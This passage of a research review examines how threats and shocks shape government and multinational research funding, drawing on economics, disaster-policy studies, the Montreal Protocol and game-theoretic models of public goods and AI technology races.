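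The result changes when the budget also has to cover equipment. Suppose salaries take 60 per cent of the original budget and equipment 40 per cent, equipment prices stay the same, and ε is still 0.2. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of equipment, doubling the budget produces about 17 per cent more research. If extra machines can make up for missing people, it might produce about 41 per cent more (assuming the common Cobb–Douglas formula, in which spending keeps its 60:40 split). A shortage of scientists therefore limits a programme less when it relies heavily on machines, as long as machines are not scarce too.

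The example treats the field as closed. A single programme can grow much faster than this by hiring from other employers in the field, but those employers then lose some of the researchers it gains. The same applies to a joint programme. Several countries have more researchers to draw on than one does, but pooling their budgets doesn't train new ones.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised the American government for continuing to subsidise companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them.

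### Moving scientists to a new topic

A government that needs results quickly can also ask researchers in other fields to switch. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what this costs using data from the National Institutes of Health, which sometimes reserves grants for topics it chooses. The data covered 2002 to 2009 (ACSH, *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*). Myers compared the wording of each call for applications with the abstracts of scientists' earlier papers to measure how far each scientist would have to move from their existing work. He then estimated how much more money it took to attract scientists who would have to move further.

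Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an early draft, which found that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, a small change in practice, took four times the usual funds. That was an extra $1 million a year, which implies a usual amount of about $330,000. The published abstract gives no single figure, only the statement that even a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

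Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and found that targeted calls may attract better scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. This part of the result is less settled, because the draft had described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as about equal. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers points out that virtually no major funder pays scientists simply to change direction. Grants are for doing research, and a scientist who needs a year to learn a new field would have no results to report for that year.

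The biggest doubt is whether results from peacetime biomedicine apply to an emergency. By late 1941 OSRD had involved most of the country's top physicists in its projects without paying them four times as much. They were afraid of Germany, and their colleagues were joining too. An acute threat may therefore reduce the money needed to get scientists to switch, a separate advantage from any increase in budgets. Myers's method can't measure this, because everyone in his data was choosing among grants in normal times.

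### Émigré chemists

Countries can also gain scientists from abroad. After the Nazis came to power in 1933, they dismissed Jewish academics, many of whom emigrated to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied the chemists among them, because chemists patent much of what they discover. They compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields, and the NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that it stayed higher into the 1950s.

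Émigrés may have chosen the United States because their fields were already growing there, or American universities may have hired only chemists in fashionable fields. To account for both possibilities, Moser and colleagues also used the fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they went, because the Nazis had dismissed them for reasons unrelated to American demand. They again found a substantial increase, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, though the figure of 31 per cent depends on which fields one compares.

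The émigrés had their effect mainly by attracting new people to their fields. American inventors already working in those fields did not become much more productive. An expert who arrives can therefore ease the limit in the salary example by training others, but the benefit takes years to build up.

The study measures what the United States gained, but Germany lost the same people, so it cannot show whether the world produced more chemistry in total. Similarly, a joint laboratory that recruits from its member countries may increase their total research or only move it. CERN's practice of training physicists from countries that had few was one way to address this.

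### The boycott after 1914

The First World War offers evidence on how ideas cross borders when people do not. Scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary, then boycotted them after the war, barring them from conferences and associations until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, shows that scientists cited recent work from abroad less and that paper titles in the two camps became less alike.

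Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research before 1914 with those who had relied on the best research from home. Those who had relied on foreign research became less productive and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. The two camps also produced much less work of the kind that earned Nobel nominations.

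As VoxEU explains, scientists who cite the best work also tend to write the best papers, possibly just because good scientists know each other. The boycott is useful because it cut scientists off from foreign research for political reasons. But it came with a war that killed students and turned laboratories over to military work. If scientists who depended on foreign research were in fields that the war disrupted more, the estimated effect of the boycott is too high. Nobel nominations are also an awkward measure for these years, since some nominators may have been unwilling to name scientists from enemy countries.

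This is strong evidence for keeping publications open, but it is less informative about joint research. In 1914 the scientists lost ordinary exchange through journals, letters and conferences. They had not been sharing a budget or dividing up a task.

A more recent paper, *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, by De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, studies how increases in American research budgets affect productivity in other countries. An increase equal to 1 per cent of the accumulated stock of federal research raised productivity abroad by about 1 per cent after 12 years. By a rough calculation in the paper, the United States keeps about half the benefit of its civilian research. The effect abroad is surprisingly large, and much of it was in poorer countries, where productivity could have risen for many other reasons over 12 years.

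The foreign gains came mainly from civilian research and much less from defence research. Moretti and colleagues did find that government-funded research in one country raised private research in the same industry elsewhere, but they studied rich countries with similar industries. If the newer result holds up, other countries benefit less from research that governments fund out of fear of a rival than from research that governments publish. They would also have a reason to share the cost of civilian research, since they already receive about half of the benefit.

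*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025) warns that future cuts to civilian research could harm American productivity more than earlier rounds of deficit reduction did. Other countries would presumably lose something too.

### What the data leave out

Five of the main studies measure effects in the United States, which had large companies, strong universities and many contractors to absorb the money. The same spending might do less in a country without them. Patents and papers are also poor measures of some of the most important research. In *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014), Moser explains that the government often classified research in physics, so scientists did not patent it. Counting patents and papers is therefore close to useless for studying nuclear weapons.

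Threats also shaped which programmes economists could study. To isolate the effects of research funding, economists need it to change suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the state of science, as it does after a war or a satellite launch. A programme that grows slowly by agreement provides no such change. The statistical literature therefore covers many mobilisations under pressure and few without it, and would do so even if both kinds were equally common or equally productive. All these studies examine what happened after the decision to spend, so they can't test whether the threat was necessary.

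None of these studies measures an effort that several governments ran together. Joint laboratories are rare, and their results spread to every member at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. A few natural experiments exist. An economist could compare Spanish physicists during Spain's 14 years outside CERN with physicists in countries that stayed, though Spain's transition to democracy in the same years would make the result hard to interpret.

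## Political science on how governments respond to shocks

Political scientists have several explanations for why governments tend to be late in deciding to fund research, a decision that economists who study research programmes usually take as given. Most of the evidence for these explanations is about disasters, budgets and patents, so it applies to joint research only by analogy.

### Policy windows

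John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that new policy needs a problem that officials consider urgent, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood. These three develop largely independently. Specialists may refine a proposal for years before an event or an election opens what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so officials tend to choose from proposals that already exist. Sputnik opened a window for the two Alabama legislators who had already wanted federal aid for students.

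*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) describes a similar case in California. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Katrina had made the danger easy to picture, though it provided no new information about California's levees.

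A window can also open without a threat. After the Democrats' landslide in 1964, Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans that its supporters had promoted for years. Kingdon's theory thus contradicts the strong form of the pressure claim. But the theory is hard to test, because once a law has passed, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political opening that came before it.

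### Which disasters changed policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, the sudden and visible harms that put a problem on the political agenda. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland compared aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes. The conditions that Birkland examined include media attention, concern among a large part of the public, organised advocates and policy ideas that already exist. American disasters have had very different results:

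| Event | Main response | Effect on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes in Alaska (1964) and San Fernando (1971) | Earthquake research programme, 1977 | Lasting, but six years after the second earthquake |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Ended more than a decade of deadlock over liability |
| Midwest floods, 1993 | Money to buy out owners on flood plains | More money for prevention, but only after a disaster |
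| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Department of Homeland Security | Less attention to natural hazards |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Reform of the emergency agency and $3.6 billion for flood control | Partly reversed the changes made after 2001 |

Organised advocates help to explain why earthquakes got a research programme before hurricanes did. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for one, while hurricane research had no comparable group of advocates. Congress created a similar programme for windstorms only in 2004, 27 years after the one for earthquakes.

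Even when Congress funded prevention, it tied most of the money to past disasters. A 1988 law let the federal government spend 10 per cent as much on prevention as it gave a state for repairs. Congress later raised the share to 15 and then 20 per cent of relief. Until 2000, no general programme paid for prevention before a disaster. From 1988 to mid-1996, prevention spending under the 1988 law was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief.

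A list of famous disasters leaves out the ordinary ones, after which little happens. Healy and Malhotra included both kinds in more than 15,000 observations, each covering one county in the years before one presidential election. When damage was 1 per cent higher, relief spending was about 0.07 per cent higher, but preparedness spending did not change significantly. This is useful evidence for the "pressure without mobilisation" cell of the table, although the pressure was local and the spending was not on research.

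A government's response can also fade before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its levee programme and planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina arrived.

### Bursts in budgets

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones think that long stability and sudden change in policy have the same cause. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, so they ignore many warning signs and leave most policies alone. Neglected problems grow, and when officials turn to one, they change policy sharply to correct it. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they borrowed from evolutionary biology.

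With several colleagues, they tested the idea on public budgets in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009). If governments adjusted spending smoothly as information came in, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. In many Western democracies they instead followed a power function, in which large changes are rare but far more common than on a bell curve:

Pr(increase greater than *x*) = *k* × *x*^(−α)

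Suppose one budget line in ten grows by more than 10 per cent in a year, and α is 2. An increase five times as large is then 25 times as rare, so one line in 250 grows by more than 50 per cent. If growth instead followed a bell curve centred on zero, with the same one in ten above 10 per cent, fewer than one line in ten billion would grow by more than 50 per cent.

The pattern appeared in both parliamentary and presidential systems. In most of them, budget increases came in sharper bursts than cuts, and local budgets were steadier than national ones. Sebok and Berki, in *Punctuated equilibrium through autocracy and democracy*, found the same general pattern in 2,892 observations covering more than 150 years of Hungarian budgets. The extremes were milder under democracy, as they had expected, on the theory that democratic governments get better information about problems and can correct them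 earlier.

Apollo's tenfold increase in a few years is therefore an extreme case of a pattern found throughout government. But analysts cannot tell from the shape of a distribution what set off each burst. Baumgartner and Jones argue that pressure can build up until a minor event or a new minister's interest is enough to set one off. Some alarming event happens almost every year, so an analyst looking for the cause of a burst will usually find an event that seems to explain it.

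### What voters reward

Politicians have less reason to prepare for a disaster if voters reward them only for helping afterwards. Healy and Malhotra tested this with data on American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In words, their equation was:

vote share of the president's party = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × the party's previous share + the county's usual level + the year's national level + error

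They used logarithms of damage and spending per person over the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself by including its usual level, so a flood-prone county that always voted Republican would not distort the result.

Healy and Malhotra found that US disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and they estimated that each additional vote cost roughly $27,000. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

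To find out whether preparedness was worth the money, they compared disaster damage with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1 per cent more reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. With average damage of $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending of $670 million, the return is:

(0.00105 × $47bn) ÷ (0.01 × $670m) ≈ $7.37 for each dollar

Levees and training last longer than one presidential term. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness saves about $15 in total, assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent depreciation a year.

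That figure is imprecise. The standard error of the 0.105 estimate implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total. A 2005 study by the Multihazard Mitigation Council, which Birkland cites, found a return of $4, which is near the bottom of that range but still looks like good value. Both estimates are averages for past projects, and further projects would probably return less if the government chose the most useful ones first.

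Healy and Malhotra also examined why voters ignored preparedness spending. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals, not as shared benefits such as debris removal. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so confusion about which president deserved credit was probably not the explanation.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked which kind of spending the government should put first; 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. The preference for prevention was almost as strong after respondents read arguments for both sides. The respondents were not a random sample, and they gave up nothing by supporting prevention in a survey. But Gilens and colleagues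 also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

The two findings can both be true. Voters may want prevention without knowing who provided it, because few of them hear about a new drainage channel, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* found that legislators were more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness, even though voters wanted more of both. Healy and Malhotra's data weakly suggest that publicity helps. In 57 communities where the federal emergency agency ran a visible local prevention scheme, Project Impact, the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to them than elsewhere, though other differences between the places could explain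 this.

The benefits of joint research arrive late and go to everyone, as do those of preparedness, which governments gained little politically from funding. If voters overlook such work mainly because they do not notice it, a government could reduce the problem by planning the research to produce a visible result early. This would not help if voters reward only payments they receive themselves.

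### Creative insecurity and how to measure a threat

In Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of creative insecurity, those who stand to lose from a new technology lobby against it, such as a company whose product is about to become obsolete or a union whose members may lose their jobs. A foreign threat, whether military or economic, makes this obstruction more dangerous for the whole country, because the government must either earn the money to import strategic goods or learn to make them at home.

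*Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (Taylor, 2017) measured innovation across countries by patents per person, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Taylor's 2018 keynote linked higher threat to more innovation, ranking conflict on five levels from no military action to war. But the scale of Taylor's chart ends at a correlation of 0.35, and even a correlation that high would account for only about 12 per cent of the variation between countries.

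*Innovation and Threats* (2020) measures the danger a country faces from other states, even when no conflict has occurred. It adds up the power of the states that could threaten the country and whose alliances differ enough from its own that they count as unfriendly. A state's power is its average share of the world total on six measures of population, industry and armed strength. Countries innovated more when the unfriendly states around them had more combined power, and the result held for different periods and versions of the equation.

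The cut-off between friendly and unfriendly is arbitrary. The study uses the median alliance score for all relevant pairs of states from 1974 to 2000, which is 0.775 on a scale where 1 means identical alliances. About half the pairs therefore count as unfriendly, however peaceful the world was. A neighbour with 5 per cent of world power adds all of that power to the measured threat if its score is 0.77, and none if its score is 0.78.

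The calculated level of threat may also differ from what ministers feared, and the study itself recommends measuring perceptions. Innovation could also cause the threat, because a country that innovates quickly may alarm its neighbours and lead them to arm. Taylor's broader definition has the opposite weakness, because almost every trading country faces some economic competition. A supporter could therefore find a threat behind the success of peaceful Switzerland as easily as behind that of Israel.

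Even if threat were measured perfectly, patents would still be indirect evidence about government decisions, because many come from companies that no government had mobilised.

### The Montreal Protocol and the ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a common counterexample to the claim that governments wait for harm before acting. It was mainly an agreement to regulate, so it falls outside the definition of coordinated research, but it is evidence on whether many governments can act together on a scientific warning. The protocol addressed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs break down the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

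| Date | Scientific evidence | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone | The United States and a few others banned most CFC sprays by the early 1980s |
| March 1985 | Models still disagreed about future losses | The Vienna Convention committed states to research, with talks on controls to follow |
| May 1985 | British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica | Talks on controls went ahead |
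| September 1987 | Nobody had yet proved the cause of the hole | The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve CFC use by 1999 |
| 1987–1988 | Flights over Antarctica and a review of the data implicated CFCs | In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000 |

When governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the worst harm people feared, a rise in skin cancer over several decades, had not yet happened. But the Antarctic measurements had come as something of a shock. They showed October ozone about 40 per cent below its earlier level, which no model had predicted.

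Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that delegates deliberately kept the ozone hole out of the talks because scientists could not explain it. Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* that the hole still made delegates more willing to act before they had proof. Both may be right, since delegates could worry about the hole without mentioning it. The hole meets most of Birkland's tests for a focusing event, because it was a sudden discovery that revealed a risk of much greater harm. It did not injure anyone at the time or give any government a deadline.

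The Montreal Protocol therefore counts against the strong form if "acute" means imminent harm, as it did for CERN. If the ozone hole counts as acute pressure, a defender of the strong form still has to explain the Vienna Convention and the earlier bans on aerosol sprays, although these were much weaker. The timing fits the weak form better. Governments agreed on research before they knew of the hole, on large cuts after its discovery, and on a complete phase-out once they knew its cause.

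Other conditions had become more favourable. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits and said it could develop substitutes within about five years. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the cuts would pay for themselves even if the United States made them alone, whereas the risks of most transformative technologies would be more expensive to reduce.

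### Preparing for a shock or building ahead

If governments mostly act during short windows, people who want joint research could prepare for the next one by writing plans, drafting agreements and training staff. They could also try to build the institution now. This has been a practical choice since the AI incidents of 2026.

The case for preparing plans is that they are cheap and that timing matters more than effort. Campaigning for a large laboratory may waste years if no minister is interested, whereas drafting a treaty costs a few salaries. In an emergency, officials take what is available, so people with a finished plan can have influence they would never have in normal times. A plan can also improve what a government does in haste, because without one it may choose whatever seems decisive.

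A plan that is ready before a shock can address the wrong problem. In early 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, proposed a new homeland security agency built around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). After the attacks, Congress created a department on similar lines and put FEMA inside it. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that the attacks had revealed no need for this, because emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon had performed fairly well and the failures had been in intelligence and border control.

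FEMA lost its preparedness work to another part of the new Department of Homeland Security and got it back only in 2006, after Katrina. Equipment funding followed a rough idea of fairness, so some small cities had plenty while New York and Washington had too little. Birkland concludes that policy made in alarm weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. His case is plausible but not conclusive, because he dates FEMA's decline to before the September 11 attacks and Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency.

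Supporters of building institutions before a crisis can point out that some work has to be done in advance, even if a plan is ready. COVID-19 vaccines needed 30 years of earlier research, and physicists cannot be trained in the months after a shock when governments are open to major change. A standing institution also finds its mistakes early, when they do less harm. In an emergency, a government can quickly expand an existing institution, as the United States did with BARDA, the biomedical agency it had set up 14 years before the pandemic.

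The cost of waiting ready can be small relative to the loss. Suppose that a standby institution costs $50 million a year and that each year brings a 5 per cent chance of an emergency in which it would be useful. It breaks even if it saves this much per emergency:

$50m ÷ 0.05 = $1bn

One forecast put American losses from COVID-19 at $26 billion a day. At that rate, ending a similar pandemic an hour earlier would save enough to cover the cost of an international research institution. This assumes that the institution still exists when the emergency arrives and is working on the right problem.

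Neither is certain, because an institution built in quiet times has to survive them. Public concern fades, as it does in the cycle of pandemic funding. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters there named them as the top concern. (The second question allowed only one answer, so the real fall was smaller.)

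Project Impact shows that a useful programme may have little protection from cancellation. FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, started it in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. The next administration cancelled it in February 2001, the same day an earthquake hit the Seattle area. Local officials there credited the programme with limiting the damage. Birkland notes that it was too new for firm evidence of its value and had few local champions. It was also Witt's initiative rather than a mandate from Congress, so FEMA could end it without a change in the law.

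## Theory of research shared between states

Forgetful voters and overloaded ministers can explain why governments start research late. Economists find a similar delay even among attentive, patient governments, because each would rather let another country pay. The severity of this problem depends on what kind of good the research produces.

### Best efforts and mutual restraint

People can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily withhold it. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the supply. For a single-best-effort good, such as a vaccine design, only the most successful attempt matters. A mutual-restraint good, such as the absence of a banned weapon, lasts only while every country that could build the weapon holds back. In a table of Barrett's types, the research group AI Impacts (2016)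 lists knowledge under single best effort and nuclear non-proliferation under mutual restraint.

In one respect, it is easier for states to do research together than to agree to stop it. One state or a small group can supply a single-best-effort good, so a reluctant country can't block it, whereas a ban needs the agreement of the countries that least want one.

Producing the knowledge may still depend on many contributors, as it did in the genome project and does at ITER.

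Who pays depends on how the cost of the project, *c*, compares with what each state thinks success is worth to it:

| Condition | Likely result |
|---|---|
| One state's value is at least *c* | That state can pay alone, and the others benefit free |
| No single value reaches *c*, but the values of a group do | The group can pay, if its members agree on shares |
| All the values together are less than *c* | Nobody pays |

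Suppose that a project costs 100 and that states A, B, C and D value success at 60, 30, 20 and 5. A will not pay for it alone, and A and B together would pay at most 90. Adding C raises the most they would pay to 110, which is enough. If A, B or C refuses to pay, the remaining states, including D, would pay at most 95, which is too little to fund the project. Only D can therefore refuse to pay and still enjoy the result.

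A, B and C have only 10 to spare between them, and each can threaten to leave unless it gets most of that. Each may also hesitate to pay first. A treaty that takes effect only after enough states ratify it removes the second problem, because no member risks paying for a project that the others then abandon.

### How a shock can restore a project

Now suppose the project would protect the four states from a danger that may not be real. If it is real, they would lose 300, 150, 100 and 25 without the project. If they all think the chance of this is 20 per cent, they value the project at 60, 30, 20 and 5, as before. If they think the chance is 10 per cent, their values halve to a total of 57.5 and the project fails.

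| Believed chance of danger | Total value | Smallest group that can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.5 | None |
| 18% | 103.5 | All four |
| 20% | 115 | A, B and C |
| 24% | 138 | A and B |
| 35% | 201 | A alone |

A fairly weak warning can restore the project. If the chance that the danger is real is 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose an event then occurs that is 2.25 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, which is a 20 per cent chance. Governments could therefore rationally refuse to pay before the event and agree to pay after it. This mechanism supports the pressure claim without assuming panic or short-sightedness.

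However, the mechanism supports only the weak form of the claim. States also value research more when it looks more likely to succeed, as an atomic bomb did after the British MAUD report in 1941. A project can also become affordable because its cost falls. Either change could start a programme even when nobody feels more threatened.

A joint project also needs several governments to revise their beliefs. If only A raises its estimate from 10 to 20 per cent, the total rises to just 87.5. A very alarming event creates a different problem. If it raises A's estimate to 35 per cent, A will pay for everything and its partners will have little reason to contribute. The same pressure that makes a joint project possible can therefore lead to a national one instead if it is strong enough. This may partly explain why COVID-19 produced mainly national vaccine programmes, although competition for early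 doses also mattered.

### Why large states pay more

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) concludes that states acting in their own interest will together provide too little of a shared good, and that the larger states will pay more than their proportional share. The paper supports this with data from NATO and the United Nations.

Both conclusions appear in an example where the amount of research can vary. Each unit of research costs 1, and once there are *Q* units, another is worth 60 ÷ *Q* to A and 30 ÷ *Q* to B. A keeps buying until *Q* is 60. By then another unit is worth only 0.5 to B, so B buys nothing. Together they would have gained by continuing to 90 units, where the combined value of another unit equals its cost (60 ÷ 90 + 30 ÷ 90 = 1). They end up with two-thirds of that amount, and A pays for all of it while receiving two-thirds of the benefit.

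A contribution formula, such as CERN's scale based on national income, fixes the shares in advance so that B can't wait for A to pay. But the formula has to roughly match what members gain. In the project that costs 100, equal shares of 33.3 would leave B and C worse off than if there were no project. Shares in proportion to value, about 54.5, 27.3 and 18.2, leave all three better off. A cap on the largest share can also prevent a project from being funded. B and C will pay at most 50 between them, so the three cannot fund this project if A's share is capped at 45 per cent.

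The contracts that members get back under a fair-return rule give each of them a private benefit on top of the shared one. Suppose that for every 100 a member pays, it gains 10 in jobs and know-how. The group then needs to value the result at only 90. However, if splitting up the contracts raises the project's cost by more than about 11 per cent, the rule does more harm than good:

0.9 × 111 ≈ 100

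ITER's in-kind system gives members a similar private benefit, and it carries the same risk.

### When partners fear each other's gains

So far A has had no objection to B's benefit. If the result also brings military or commercial advantage, A may count part of B's gain as its own loss. Suppose that A, B and C each subtract a fraction *w* of what the technology is worth to the other two:

| State | Value of joining |
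|---|---|
| A | 60 − 50*w* |
| B | 30 − 80*w* |
| C | 20 − 90*w* |
| Total | 110 − 220*w* |

The total falls below 100 once *w* exceeds about 0.045, so the project fails if each state counts even 5 per cent of its partners' gains as a loss to itself. The threshold is this low because the total in this example starts only slightly above 100. A much more useful project would still go ahead if the states were more suspicious of each other. C loses the most value because its partners gain more than it does.

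*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists risks that rival states might fear in cooperating on AI safety research. The research could advance AI capabilities in general, or a rival's in particular. Cooperation could expose sensitive information, for instance if researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to model cyberattacks on it. It could also give a hostile partner opportunities to do harm. These risks vary by topic, so states might share some lines of research but not others.

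### Knowledge of a rival's progress

Some models describe states that compete to develop a dangerous technology. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, two states each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. The winner deploys the technology safely with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise a disaster hits both states. A state's expected payoff is:

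own safety × Pr(win) + (1 − η) × rival's safety × Pr(rival wins)

The parameter η measures enmity. At η = 0 a state does not mind who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, decisiveness, measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory.

If decisiveness is extremely high and both states know the gap between them, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader chooses full safety.

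Telling rival states how far apart they are can reduce or increase risk, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners, while one that learns it is close may cut more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. This suggests that openness is safer early on, when luck still matters a lot.

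Four cases illustrate the model. The space race had a small, public gap and high risk. The missile race of the 1950s had a supposedly large gap that the Soviet Union exaggerated, and the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was behind. South Africa hid its nuclear programme and avoided setting off a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states publicly stay far behind the nuclear powers. These cases do not test the theory, because there is only one for each combination and they were chosen to illustrate it.

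### Sharing the technology itself

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager examine a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange, in which states that renounce nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power.

Cash would be a less reliable way than shared knowledge to persuade a laggard to stop racing. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it could stop paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise. When the prize is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from the laggard, as Britain found when the Americans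 restricted the exchange of atomic information in 1943.

Sharing safety methods can also lead states to take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that states may respond this way to safer technology, which cancels part of the benefit.

Work from 2025 and 2026 is more optimistic about restraint, largely because of its assumptions about payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns AI with general human-level abilities, gives each country a payoff of 5 if both cooperate. A country that races while its rival cooperates gets 3, and the rival gets 0. Neither country has reason to race if it expects the other to cooperate, but each may still race out of fear that the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma, in which two outcomes are stable, both states cooperating or both racing.

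In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow losing control of AI to be worse than losing to a rival. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. As states come to see the catastrophe as worse, they move from racing to pausing, a change of belief similar to the one in the funding example. In the 2023 model, by contrast, a disaster is never worse than defeat by a complete enemy. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over whether disaster can be worse than defeat. The preprint offers survey evidence that people see the danger as increasing, but governments may weigh it differently against defeat.

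Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities move ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Two equally advanced firms prefer to keep pace with safety if racing carries a large enough risk:

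risk of disaster ≥ (1 − *g*) × growth in profits when both advance at full speed

If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year and *g* is 0.5, the risk has to be at least 5 per cent a year. With *g* at 0.8, a risk of 2 per cent is enough. Joint safety research could therefore make restraint easier, though the firms might still race, because at intermediate risks both racing and restraint are stable. Nobody in the model pays for the safety research, so the model does not address the funding problem that A, B and C faced. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

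### Membership, votes and flexibility

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states choose rules to solve particular problems. They offer 16 conjectures, several of which conflict when applied to joint research. For example, membership should be restricted if members are tempted to cheat, but wider if they are quarrelling over who gains more. In a larger group, a partner's gain matters less and there are more ways to trade concessions. A project with military uses is likely to have both problems.

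A wide membership brings in more money and experts, but it also slows negotiations. Suppose that each member approves a proposal with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. With three members, a rule of unanimity lets 86 per cent of proposals through. With 24 members, it lets through only 29 per cent:

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

Majority voting would allow quick decisions, and Koremenos and colleagues expect individual members to have less control as membership grows. But they also expect states to want vetoes when a decision's consequences are uncertain, as they usually are in research, and the largest contributors to demand more votes. A large new research body would therefore have to persuade cautious members to accept majority voting before it could act quickly.

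Flexible agreements create a similar difficulty. States can accept more uncertainty if they can renegotiate or leave, but renegotiation takes longer with more members and gives each of them a chance to hold out for better terms. Short agreements also work badly for slow construction projects.

Koremenos and colleagues explicitly exclude crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones, so their conjectures are more useful for designing an institution in quiet times than for predicting what governments will accept in an emergency.

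### Predictions that historical cases could refute

| Prediction | What would count against it | Historical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks raise spending by changing beliefs | A large response to an event that revealed nothing new about the danger | California's flood bonds after Hurricane Katrina count against it |
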